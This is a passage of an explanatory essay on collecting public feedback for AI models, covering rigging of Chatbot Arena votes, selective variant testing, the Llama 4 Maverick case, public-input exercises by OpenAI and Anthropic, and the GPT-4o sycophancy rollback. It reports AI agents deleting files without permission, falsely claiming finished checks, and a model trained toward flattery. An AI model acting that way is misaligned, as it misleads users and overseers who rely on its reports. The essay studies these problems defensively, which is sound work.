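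Activity limits that are too low drive away honest users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary users' activity, for example the median. But a limit at the median would restrict half of them, so a much higher one seems better.

Sites can also make each vote more expensive for attackers. Puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software take up honest users' time, and attackers can pay a service to solve them. Sites could instead give less weight to repeated prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that attackers would then have to spend about $2.20 on each new prompt, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. That estimate may be far too high, because Min and colleagues' software still recognised models from responses to prompts it hadn't seen. This defence also gives less weight to honest questions that many people ask.

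Automatic bot checks aren't enough on their own. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to the live Chatbot Arena and submitted votes despite its bot detection. They voted only for ties, to avoid affecting the ranking.

A clever voting rule does not make up for weak checks either. Bridging, which rewards support across opposed groups, makes extra votes from one side less valuable, but attackers can exploit the power it gives small groups. In the earlier Polis example, 20 fake accounts voting against statement Y would lower its score from 0.44 to 0.02 if the software treated them as a third group.

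### Identity checks and privacy

Identity checks can change who takes part and what they ask. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Someone may decide not to ask about an abortion, a mental illness or their government, although the developer especially needs feedback on such conversations. Suppose 10 of the 60 users who prefer D and 25 of the 40 who prefer N leave because of a check. D's share rises from 60% to 77% (50 of 65), even though every remaining vote is real.

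A developer can get most of the protection without learning anyone's name. A separate service could check that each person is real and hasn't registered before, then give them a random code to vote with. Thieves could still target the service, and the text of a conversation can still reveal who wrote it.

How strictly developers check voters' identities should depend on how they will use the answers. An anonymous complaint about a wrong dose is useful because the developer can look up the dose. A vote that sets the default for everyone needs better evidence that each voter is a different person. Developers can also count verified and unverified votes separately. A large gap between the two results may come from fake accounts or from real people who avoid the check, so developers should investigate it before discarding the unverified votes.

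### Looking for unusual votes

Developers can also compare each account's votes with normal voting patterns. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate how likely an ordinary user would be to cast the same votes, and flag accounts whose votes are more unusual than those of 99% of ordinary users. The test catches attackers who vote at random when their model doesn't appear. It also flags about 1% of honest users, which would be 50,000 people if Arena tested 5 million once each.

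Attackers can avoid the test by making their other votes match the public ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore considered publishing scores with a little noise added, so that anyone who copies them stands out. More noise catches more attackers but makes the leaderboard less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a public ranking. A developer who keeps its results private doesn't need to add noise, because attackers have no scores to copy.

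Min and colleagues tried filtering individual votes instead. Their strictest filter discarded a vote if past results gave the losing model more than a 70% chance of winning. The best rigging methods they tested still raised the target model by six or seven places under this filter, compared with nine or ten under the mildest one. Such a filter can also remove honest minority votes. If 75 users prefer D and 25 prefer N, it discards all 25 votes for N, and the developer sees a unanimous result.

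Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes should have mixed effects. They acknowledge that this is difficult when a group divides the false votes among its members or when people mix false votes with honest ones. Someone who sincerely loves one model's style could also look suspicious. Unusual votes are a good reason to send a control question or ask for a comment, but not to delete an account's votes automatically.

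### Delays and recruited panels

Delaying publication gives the developer time to investigate before a false result spreads, and prevents attackers from seeing immediately whether their votes worked. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest delaying updates, or reporting results more cautiously, when a few votes have a large influence. Arena already labels the scores of unreleased models as preliminary.

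Delaying the results can be harmful when something has gone wrong. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update after three days, and a two-week wait for feedback would have left users with it for much longer. Developers can avoid this by delaying only the published scores and having their staff read the feedback as it arrives.

None of these defences would stop a rich attacker who hires many real people to vote, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede. A recruited panel can stop such an attacker, because the developer chooses whom to invite. Suppose N gets 70% of an open vote, and the developer then asks a random sample of users. Of the 200 who reply, 42% prefer N. The margin of error is about 7 points, too small to explain the gap. If most of the people invited replied, the developer should trust the panel's result over the open vote's.

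Panels cost money and take time, and people who know they are being studied may not behave like ordinary users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues cite earlier research in which paid online workers rated texts very differently from teachers. Developers could save money by running a panel only before major decisions and when the results of an open vote change suddenly.

### Telling a campaign from a change of opinion

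Suppose 100 people vote on the meat question each week and 40% choose N. After a post on a popular forum, 250 people vote in one week and 190 of them (76%) choose N. The developer can first check the votes of people who had voted before. If 40% of them still choose N, their opinion hasn't changed and the increase comes from newcomers. If 60% now choose N, some of them have changed their minds. The developer can then survey a random sample of all users to estimate how common the view is, and ask again a month later to see whether it lasted.

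Timing and wording are less reliable clues to coordination. Many people may vote on the same day because they read the same news story, or copy a friend's comment because they agree with it.

Even honest votes can shift a ranking if a group's choice of prompts is unusual. When Fleisig and colleagues added copies of real comparisons in Hungarian to their data, one model rose from 33rd to 18th. An organised group or a Hungarian newspaper article about the leaderboard could cause such a rise. Giving each language a fixed weight would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the weights, and the results for small languages would depend on few votes.

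Discarding coordinated votes can silence people with a legitimate complaint. Suppose an update makes a model's responses unreadable for screen readers, the software that reads text aloud to blind people. An association for blind people asks its members to report the problem, and 200 of them send almost identical complaints on the same day, many from new accounts. A filter could flag this as an attack, even though every complaint is true. Blind people are a small share of users, so they would probably lose any ordinary vote, and organising may be their only way to get noticed.

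The developer can test the model with a screen reader to find out whether the complaint is true, and use a random sample to estimate how many users have the problem. It can't determine either from the number of complaints, and it doesn't have to decide whether such a campaign is legitimate.

A developer that excludes votes has a conflict of interest, because many campaigns criticise the developer. It should write the exclusion rules before the vote and apply them without looking at which option the votes support. It should also publish the result with and without the excluded votes, and give the people affected a way to object.

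## Guarding against developers who optimise for the score

Honest votes can still produce a misleading score, because developers choose which models to enter on a leaderboard. Suppose a developer writes 27 versions of the direct view (D), all of which users like exactly as much as the neutral survey (N), and has a different group of 100 users compare each version with N. Each version should get about 50 votes, but on average the luckiest gets 60. If the developer reports only that version, D appears to win by 60 to 40.

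Personal evaluations are hard to optimise for while thousands of people keep them private. Combining them into one public score gives developers a clear target and a strong reason to optimise for it. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

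In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Arena's records from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 2 million blind comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's tests took place shortly before it released Llama 4, and its total rises to 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for vision. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many variants, release the one with the best score and withhold the other results.

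How much a company gains by picking the highest-scoring of several variants depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. If 27 equally good variants each have a standard error of 10 points on Arena's Elo scale, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. A variant needs roughly 1,200 votes for a standard error of 10, and four times as many for a standard error of 5.

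| Equally good variants tested | Average error of the best score (standard error 10) | Average error of the best score (standard error 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but many models are close enough for 20 points to change their order. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model to the live site twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

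If the variants' true scores differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then appear to be about 28 points above average, of which 14 are real and 14 are luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under Arena's earlier name, argues that helping companies find their best models is good. But even the 14 real points show only that a variant suits Arena's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of the company's own users.

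### What Arena and its critics agree on

Both sides agree that companies test unreleased variants, that Arena withholds the scores of models that never become public, and that the largest companies' models get the most votes. They disagree about whether Arena had disclosed the practice. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation then running the site, published rules for anonymous testing in March 2024, including that developers would get their results privately. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and a later version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes that statement. Arena therefore seems to have disclosed the testing earlier without disclosing that developers could test many variants at once.

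LMArena also says that any developer could use this option and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. But Singh and colleagues did not learn that other companies were testing several variants until they contacted the organisers about something else, and the option mainly helps developers who know about it.

The two sides disagree most about how much selection raises scores. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result as a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If it means 3,000 votes for each variant, the method behind the table above gives about 14 points, so LMArena's estimate is plausible and the larger figures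 look too high for luck alone.

LMArena is also right that the two scores for the identical Cohere model were within the margins of error. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of several scores benefits from this kind of random variation.

LMArena is right that the error shrinks as users cast new votes, but this takes time. Suppose a variant starts with 1,200 votes and a score that is 20 points too high. If the old votes still count, 2,400 new ones reduce the error to about 7 points, and 10,800 reduce it to 2. By then the company may have been advertising its rank for weeks.

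### Who gets the votes, and what they are worth

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, a combined 29.7%. LMArena replied that the researchers had undercounted open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, with 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. Together the two categories have 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

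These shares matter because companies can use the data for training. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt users send to the model, while one whose model runs on somebody else's servers may have to request a sample of up to 20% of the prompts.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each copy's responses with those of a similar-sized Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. The increase from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain the study is known for. The improvement did not extend to MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, where the copy with the most Arena data scored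 65.9% and the copy with none scored 66.5%.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language-model judge and no human votes, so the 112% doesn't apply to the real leaderboard. The objection to the number is fair, but Arena's own later work supports the broader claim that its data can raise a model's rank. In October 2026, Arena described training an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million of its users' votes combined with rubric scores. The model rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. This may be because its pictures became better for everyone, or mainly because they came closer to the taste of Arena's voters.

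LMArena has also argued that companies can't plan for its prompts because around 70% of them are new each month. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Both figures can be true, and neither shows whether companies can optimise for Arena, since a model can learn what kind of response Arena's users like without seeing the exact prompts in advance.

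### The Llama 4 Maverick case

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put it second. The version that people could download was a different model. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

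Users had honestly preferred the experimental model, but a developer choosing a model from their votes would have got a different one. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. The old rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

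Anyone could read the published comparisons to see what voters had been choosing between. The technology site The Decoder suggested that detailed, well-structured responses with clear formatting might explain the high score, and reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style. Even in fifth place, it would still have looked like one of the best models available. LMArena had to test the version Meta had released to discover the gap between the two.

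### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena estimates the effects of a response's length, headings, lists and bold text along with the models' scores, as it does for the response's position on the screen. The adjusted ranking shows how the models would compare if their responses had the same style.

Arena found that length has by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a coefficient of 0.24 for length and 0.03 for headings. Between two equally strong models, a response that is one unit longer on the normalised scale should therefore win about 56% of the votes, an advantage of about 41 Elo points. One more unit of headings is an advantage of about five points.

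D won the meat question 60–40, which gave it a lead of 70 points. If D was one unit longer than N, the adjustment would cut that lead to 29 points, which means we would expect D to win by only 54–46 if the responses were equally long.

LMArena later adjusted for emojis and emotional tone as well. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

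As in the PRISM survey, longer responses may do better partly because they contain more useful information, in which case adjusting for length takes away credit that a model deserves. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since cheerful responses may also be better ones. To measure the effect of length alone, a developer can instead ask users to choose between a short and a long version of a response with the same content.

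Another weakness is that the adjustment covers only features that someone has thought to measure, so a company can move on to others, such as flattery or a confident tone. Companies may also train such habits into their models by accident. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting preferences in people and models, found that a significant bias could arise even when biased examples made up less than 1% of the training data.

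If Arena adjusted for directness as well, D's lead over N might disappear, even though the 60 users want directness, so it makes sense to publish the ranking both with and without the adjustment. Qualities that voters can't easily check are better measured separately. Since July 2026, Arena has also had a leaderboard that takes the factual accuracy of responses into account.

### Arena's income and its current rules

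Arena is now a large business. It earns money by selling evaluations to enterprises, model labs and developers, according to its *FAQ*. It launched this service in September 2025, when users were casting more than 2 million votes a month. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Arena raised $150 million in January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the $200 million round in October valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

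Arena therefore sells services to the kind of company it ranks. It has promised to evaluate every public model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. Singh and colleagues collected their data before the paid service existed, so their study can't show whether Arena has kept this promise. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, which lets outsiders check some of its work but not its private tests, where favouritism would be hardest to notice.

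Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants of an unreleased model, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before the test ends. If they release a model tested this way, Arena labels its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. The rules don't specify how many votes are enough. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to wait for 2,000, but only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

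Arena has tightened its rules most on the problem Maverick raised, a tested model that differs from the released one. A company that wants an official score before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must then release it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. Companies also can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

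Singh and colleagues found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters while officially listing only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, but it hasn't adopted their two most important proposals, to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit on the number of variants. Arena requires at least 20% of comparisons to be between public models, so unreleased models may appear in up to 80%.

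### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which users gave real work to AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system). According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the index focuses on three behaviours: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task that isn't finished. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, but Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't done.

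For its general agent ranking, Arena lets users approve or disapprove after each turn, counts messages that praise or complain about the work, and checks whether users accept the result after correcting an agent. Arena says it assigns models to sessions at random, so no model gets easier tasks than the others. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 60%, that model gets credit for a 10-point improvement. When Arena launched the ranking in June 2026, it averaged these three signals with two technical ones, and it revised the signals in November. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions.

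A user's approval is a poor guide to the failures in the Alignment Index. Someone who believes an agent's false report that all the checks passed will probably press approve. The user's instructions are more informative, because an evaluator can compare them with what the agent did.

The general ranking and the Alignment Index are useful together. If a company trained its agents only to win approval, they might learn to present unfinished work as finished. Their general score would rise, but their Alignment Index score should fall if Arena can detect the false claims. Arena argues in its funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, that fixed tests stop working once models notice they are being tested. Sessions with real users are harder to recognise as tests, although companies can now optimise for the Alignment Index too.

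### Designing a score that is harder to exploit

If an evaluator publishes every submission, readers can correct for selection. A reader who knows that a model was the best of 27 similar variants, each scored with a standard error of 10 points, can subtract up to 20 points. But companies may stop testing early versions if a bad result will embarrass them, and users would then lose a chance to influence those models. The evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing the results under code names, and only after the company has released the final model.

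Limiting how many variants a company can test reduces the error itself. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing at most three at a time, which would lower the average error from 20 points to 8 if the variants were equally good. But a company could test nine batches of three and still choose from 27, so the limit should apply to each release.

The most effective protection against lucky scores is to count only votes that users cast after a model's release. A company then gains no advantage from luck by releasing the best of 27 variants, or of any other number, whether or not it discloses the others. The evaluator should get the model from the same public service or download as everyone else, which also prevents another Maverick case. New models would have to wait, perhaps for several days, to get a rank, and the rule doesn't stop companies from tuning models to please Arena's voters.

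Private tests can reveal whether a developer has tuned a model to the score. Suppose 100 users each write a test, and the evaluator shows the developer 70 of the tests and keeps 30 private. If the model's pass rate rises from 60% to 85% on the 70 shared tests but only from 60% to 64% on the private ones, most of the improvement is specific to the tests the developer saw.

A prompt is no longer private once the evaluator sends it to a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can record it. Criteria are easier to protect, since the model doesn't need to see them. But the developer can't fix a problem without a description of it, so the evaluator can reveal each criterion after using it, along with the responses that failed, and then replace it with a new one.

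Replacing tests regularly also limits how long a company can benefit from a leaked one, but it makes scores from different months harder to compare. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, retiring one of four models while the mix of tasks was changing changed the ranking. An evaluator who replaces a quarter of the tests each month should therefore also run several older models on the new tests.

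Developers can fool themselves in the same way when they choose between their own experiments. A team that has tried 27 versions of a response should show the winner to 100 new users before changing anything. If the winner gets at least 60 votes again, it is probably better than N, because a response only as good as N would get that many about 3% of the time.

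## Turning the result into a change in the model

Once a result has held up with new users, the developer has to decide what to do about it. Of the 100 users, 60 prefer the direct view (D) on whether it is wrong to eat meat, and 40 prefer the neutral survey (N). The developer could revise its model specification (the written statement of how its models should behave), add a test that every new version must pass before release, train the model on the votes, add a setting that lets users choose D or N, or change nothing and explain why. A mistake does more harm when it affects everyone and is hard to undo, so actions that carry those risks need stronger evidence.

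| Action | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Add a release test | One failure that somebody has confirmed |
| Offer a setting | A disagreement that persists when the same people answer again |
| Revise the specification | A representative sample, support in every large group, and approval of the exact wording |
| Train on the judgements | The same, plus a check for side effects that doesn't rely on the training signal |
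| Decline a popular request | A reason that outsiders can check |

A release test needs the least evidence because it doesn't change the model. If one pharmacist reports a dangerous dose and a medical reference confirms the error, the developer can add the question to its tests the same day. A user setting takes work to build, but if the developer overestimates demand, people who don't use it are unaffected. Training needs the most evidence because it also changes responses to prompts that nobody has judged, and it can exaggerate a preference held by only a narrow majority.

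The evidence needed to change a specification should also depend on the kind of rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. Most hard rules are prohibitions, for example on helping to make a bomb. Among the defaults, tone can adapt to context, while truthfulness and objectivity change only if the user explicitly asks. A survey could justify a new default for tone, since users who dislike it can ask for a different one, but relaxing a hard rule would take much more evidence.

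Rewriting the specification doesn't by itself change the model. OpenAI usually describes behaviour it expects its models to reach within about three months, and acknowledges that training can lag behind. A revision therefore needs a test to show when the model follows it.

### OpenAI's August 2025 exercise

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to turn public input into new rules. It used the study that later produced CoVal, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. All could read English, and they could explain their choices in their native language. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some earlier changes.

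Participants didn't have to read OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their ranking. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its own rules by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time, with particularly high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated at the boundaries of acceptable speech, namely political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

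As with CoVal's scores, disagreement among people limits how high this figure can be. If the 80% counts individual choices between pairs, the more popular option must have received at least 80% of the choices on average, so most pairs were much less divisive than D and N. The average could also hide a group that often disagrees with the ranker. If 80 people agree with the ranker 90% of the time and the other 20 agree only 40% of the time, overall agreement is 80%.

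It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. The rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, for example, leaves a lot to interpretation. A developer could test how much the Model Spec contributes by having the ranker rank the responses without it. If agreement fell only from 80% to 75%, the written rules would account for just five percentage points.

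### From a disagreement to new wording

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest gaps into proposals. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied where participants and the ranker disagreed, read the participants' explanations and suggested changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then ranked the same responses again using the changed wording, and OpenAI selected proposals that brought the new rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI ran this method on large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and on one conversation at a time to find subtler problems. The two variants produced many of the same proposals.

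In the human-led version, a researcher read through the preferences and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher could notice things the automated version missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI doesn't think one person could keep up with the reading as the number of participants grows.

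The automated version can become majority rule without anyone choosing it. Suppose the current specification favours N on the meat question, so the ranker agrees with 40 of the 100 users. A model proposes a rule that favours D, agreement rises to 60, and the proposal passes. The calculation leaves out that the 40 care three times as much, and that most of the 60 would accept N. The developer should therefore check how a proposal changes each group's agreement. The developer should also test the wording on prompts that the model didn't use to write it, because the best of many proposals may have scored well partly by luck.

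OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants. This matters because someone can prefer a response without wanting the rule that a researcher or model infers from it. A user might choose response D for its clear writing but strongly object to a rule telling the model to take sides on every moral question. The check seems feasible, since most participants returned for CoVal's second study. They could have read the old and new wording, seen a few responses written under each, and said which rule they meant.

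### What OpenAI adopted, postponed and refused

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications, where the Model Spec already matched participants' views but was badly worded, and changes of principle. Its internal reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey couldn't measure. The company says it is less likely to change rules with higher authority.

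OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives examples of the decisions, including an adopted clarification of the rule on persuasive political content. The old wording allowed "general" content of this kind unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording specifies that the content must be for a broad or unspecified audience, and that the rule is the same for every topic, politician and party.

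A large share of participants also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this, but postponed the change because it needed more research and better safeguards. It refused a third request, for political content tailored to particular people or groups, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibits individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they are sent.

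Of these three requests, OpenAI adopted the one that clarified its existing policy but not the two that would have let users do something new. Its reasons for caution are plausible. But users who judge a consultation by whether it changes what they can do with the model would see little change in these examples.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the principles for training a language model. The training method was Constitutional AI, in which a model compares responses according to written principles, called a constitution, and its choices replace some of the human votes.

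In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults with a representative mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on statements in Polis and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding statements of their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

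The researchers then turned the statements into training principles:

- They removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so.
- They ranked the rest with Polis's formula, multiplying the agreement rates of two opinion groups.
- They split the statements into separate ideas and kept the top 95, because Anthropic's existing constitution also contained 95 ideas.
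- They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between responses.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern. The objection is partly right, but the threshold was stricter than a simple majority. The lowest-ranked statement included scored 0.723. Since neither group's rate of agreement can exceed 1, at least about 72% of each group must have agreed with it. However, a minority spread across both groups could still lose every time.

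The rewording may also have changed what people asked for. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. Many responses could meet the original standard, but the instruction favors the more respectful of any two, even when both are already polite. Neither version specifies when respect should give way to frankness, and the researchers left such conflicts between principles to the model.

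They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The two models performed almost identically in mathematics and on a broad knowledge exam, and hired raters found them about equally helpful. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

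On questions from US opinion surveys, the model trained on the public constitution gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of the public across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that followed their rules more closely could give answers less like their own.

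These tests measured general effects and didn't check each principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of constitutions, found no studies of how closely such a model follows a particular principle. People other than the 1,002 participants rated the finished models, so the results can't show whether the participants recognised their wishes in the model. A developer could ask the participants, and could write a test for each principle before training begins.

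### Public input in 2026

Anthropic has since moved from a list of short principles to a long explanation of the values it wants its model Claude to have. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges external reviewers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Experts can point out contradictions and bad reasoning, but asking them doesn't show how many users support a rule.

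Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. According to xskill's Russian summary, Anthropic wants these discussions to influence the constitution, the values it trains and the behaviour it tests. The discussions also inspired an experiment in which Claude could use a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments at important moments.

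For a much larger project in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to discuss their hopes and fears about AI with an AI interviewer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that nearly 81,000 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company uses its research on how AI affects people to change Claude's behaviour, write new evaluations and improve its products. The interviews are a good way to discover problems nobody thought to ask about, but they can't show how common a problem is, because the participants were volunteers who already used Claude.

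OpenAI says public feedback is one of the regular reasons it updates the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, which tests as many of the document's statements as possible with a few scenarios each. OpenAI uses the tests to find places where its models break the rules or interpret them differently than intended. This makes public input more useful, because someone who complains about a response can find out whether the response broke a rule or the rule itself needs to change.

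The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a more ambitious goal in 2025, when he said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", as quoted in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). Someone would have to choose the weights, and the public in Collective Constitutional AI seems to have wanted a model that often stays out of moral and political disputes instead.

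Consulting religious groups instead of averaging opinions can favour some traditions and distort others, according to an anthropologist cited in Fortune. A theologian may also know a tradition much better than most of its followers and still disagree with them about what a chatbot should say. Developers can use these consultations to write better options, then ask a broad sample of believers and non-believers to compare them.

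### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering, shows the risk of training on an aggregate without testing its side effects. The update combined a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with better use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

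A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 8 points and a flattering one 7, while the thumbs signal gives them 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% and thumbs for 20%, the honest response scores 7.6 and the flattering one 7.4. If the weights change to 70% and 30%, the honest response scores 7.4 and the flattering one 7.6.

User trials reassured OpenAI, but they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured what the model had just learned to increase. Offline tests also generally looked good. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, even though its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said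 it should have paid closer attention to its testers' doubts.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could respond quickly because it still had the old version and people were watching the feedback. A change to a model needs both precautions, even when it has passed every test.

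Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also began adding flattery tests to its release process, planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

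*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* collects reactions to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, calls it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Steven Adler hopes OpenAI will have tests for every goal in the Model Spec. OpenAI's later Model Spec Evals are a step towards this, though a few examples per rule can't cover every situation.

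Lowe's caution is reasonable, but we can't tell from this one failure how much harm the thumbs data did, since several changes happened together. A developer could find out by training one version with the data and one without it, then testing both for flattery. Using thumbs to find conversations that staff should read is safer than training on them. If a developer does train on them, it should judge the result by something else, such as whether the model corrects a user who is wrong. It should also test for flattery separately from warmth, which mattered to many people in the later campaign to keep GPT-4o.

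### A report for the 100 users

A short report can give the same information to the staff who write rules, train models and approve releases. For the meat question, suppose the 100 users are a random sample and also rated each response separately, as in the earlier thumbs example. The percentages in brackets are 95% ranges, which allow for chance in who was sampled.

| Item | Finding or proposal |
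|---|---|
| Behaviour | How the model answers a contested moral question |
| First choice | 60% prefer D (50–69%) and 40% prefer N (31–50%) |
| Stability | 90 of 100 users made the same choice two weeks later |
| Acceptance of N | 83% of D's supporters (72–91%) and all of N's (91–100%) |
| Acceptance of D | 63% of N's supporters (47–76%) and all of D's (94–100%) |
| Strongest objection | Most users want an answer, and a survey can seem evasive |
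| Proposed change | Survey the main views by default and offer to give a direct one. Give it if the user asks or has chosen that setting |
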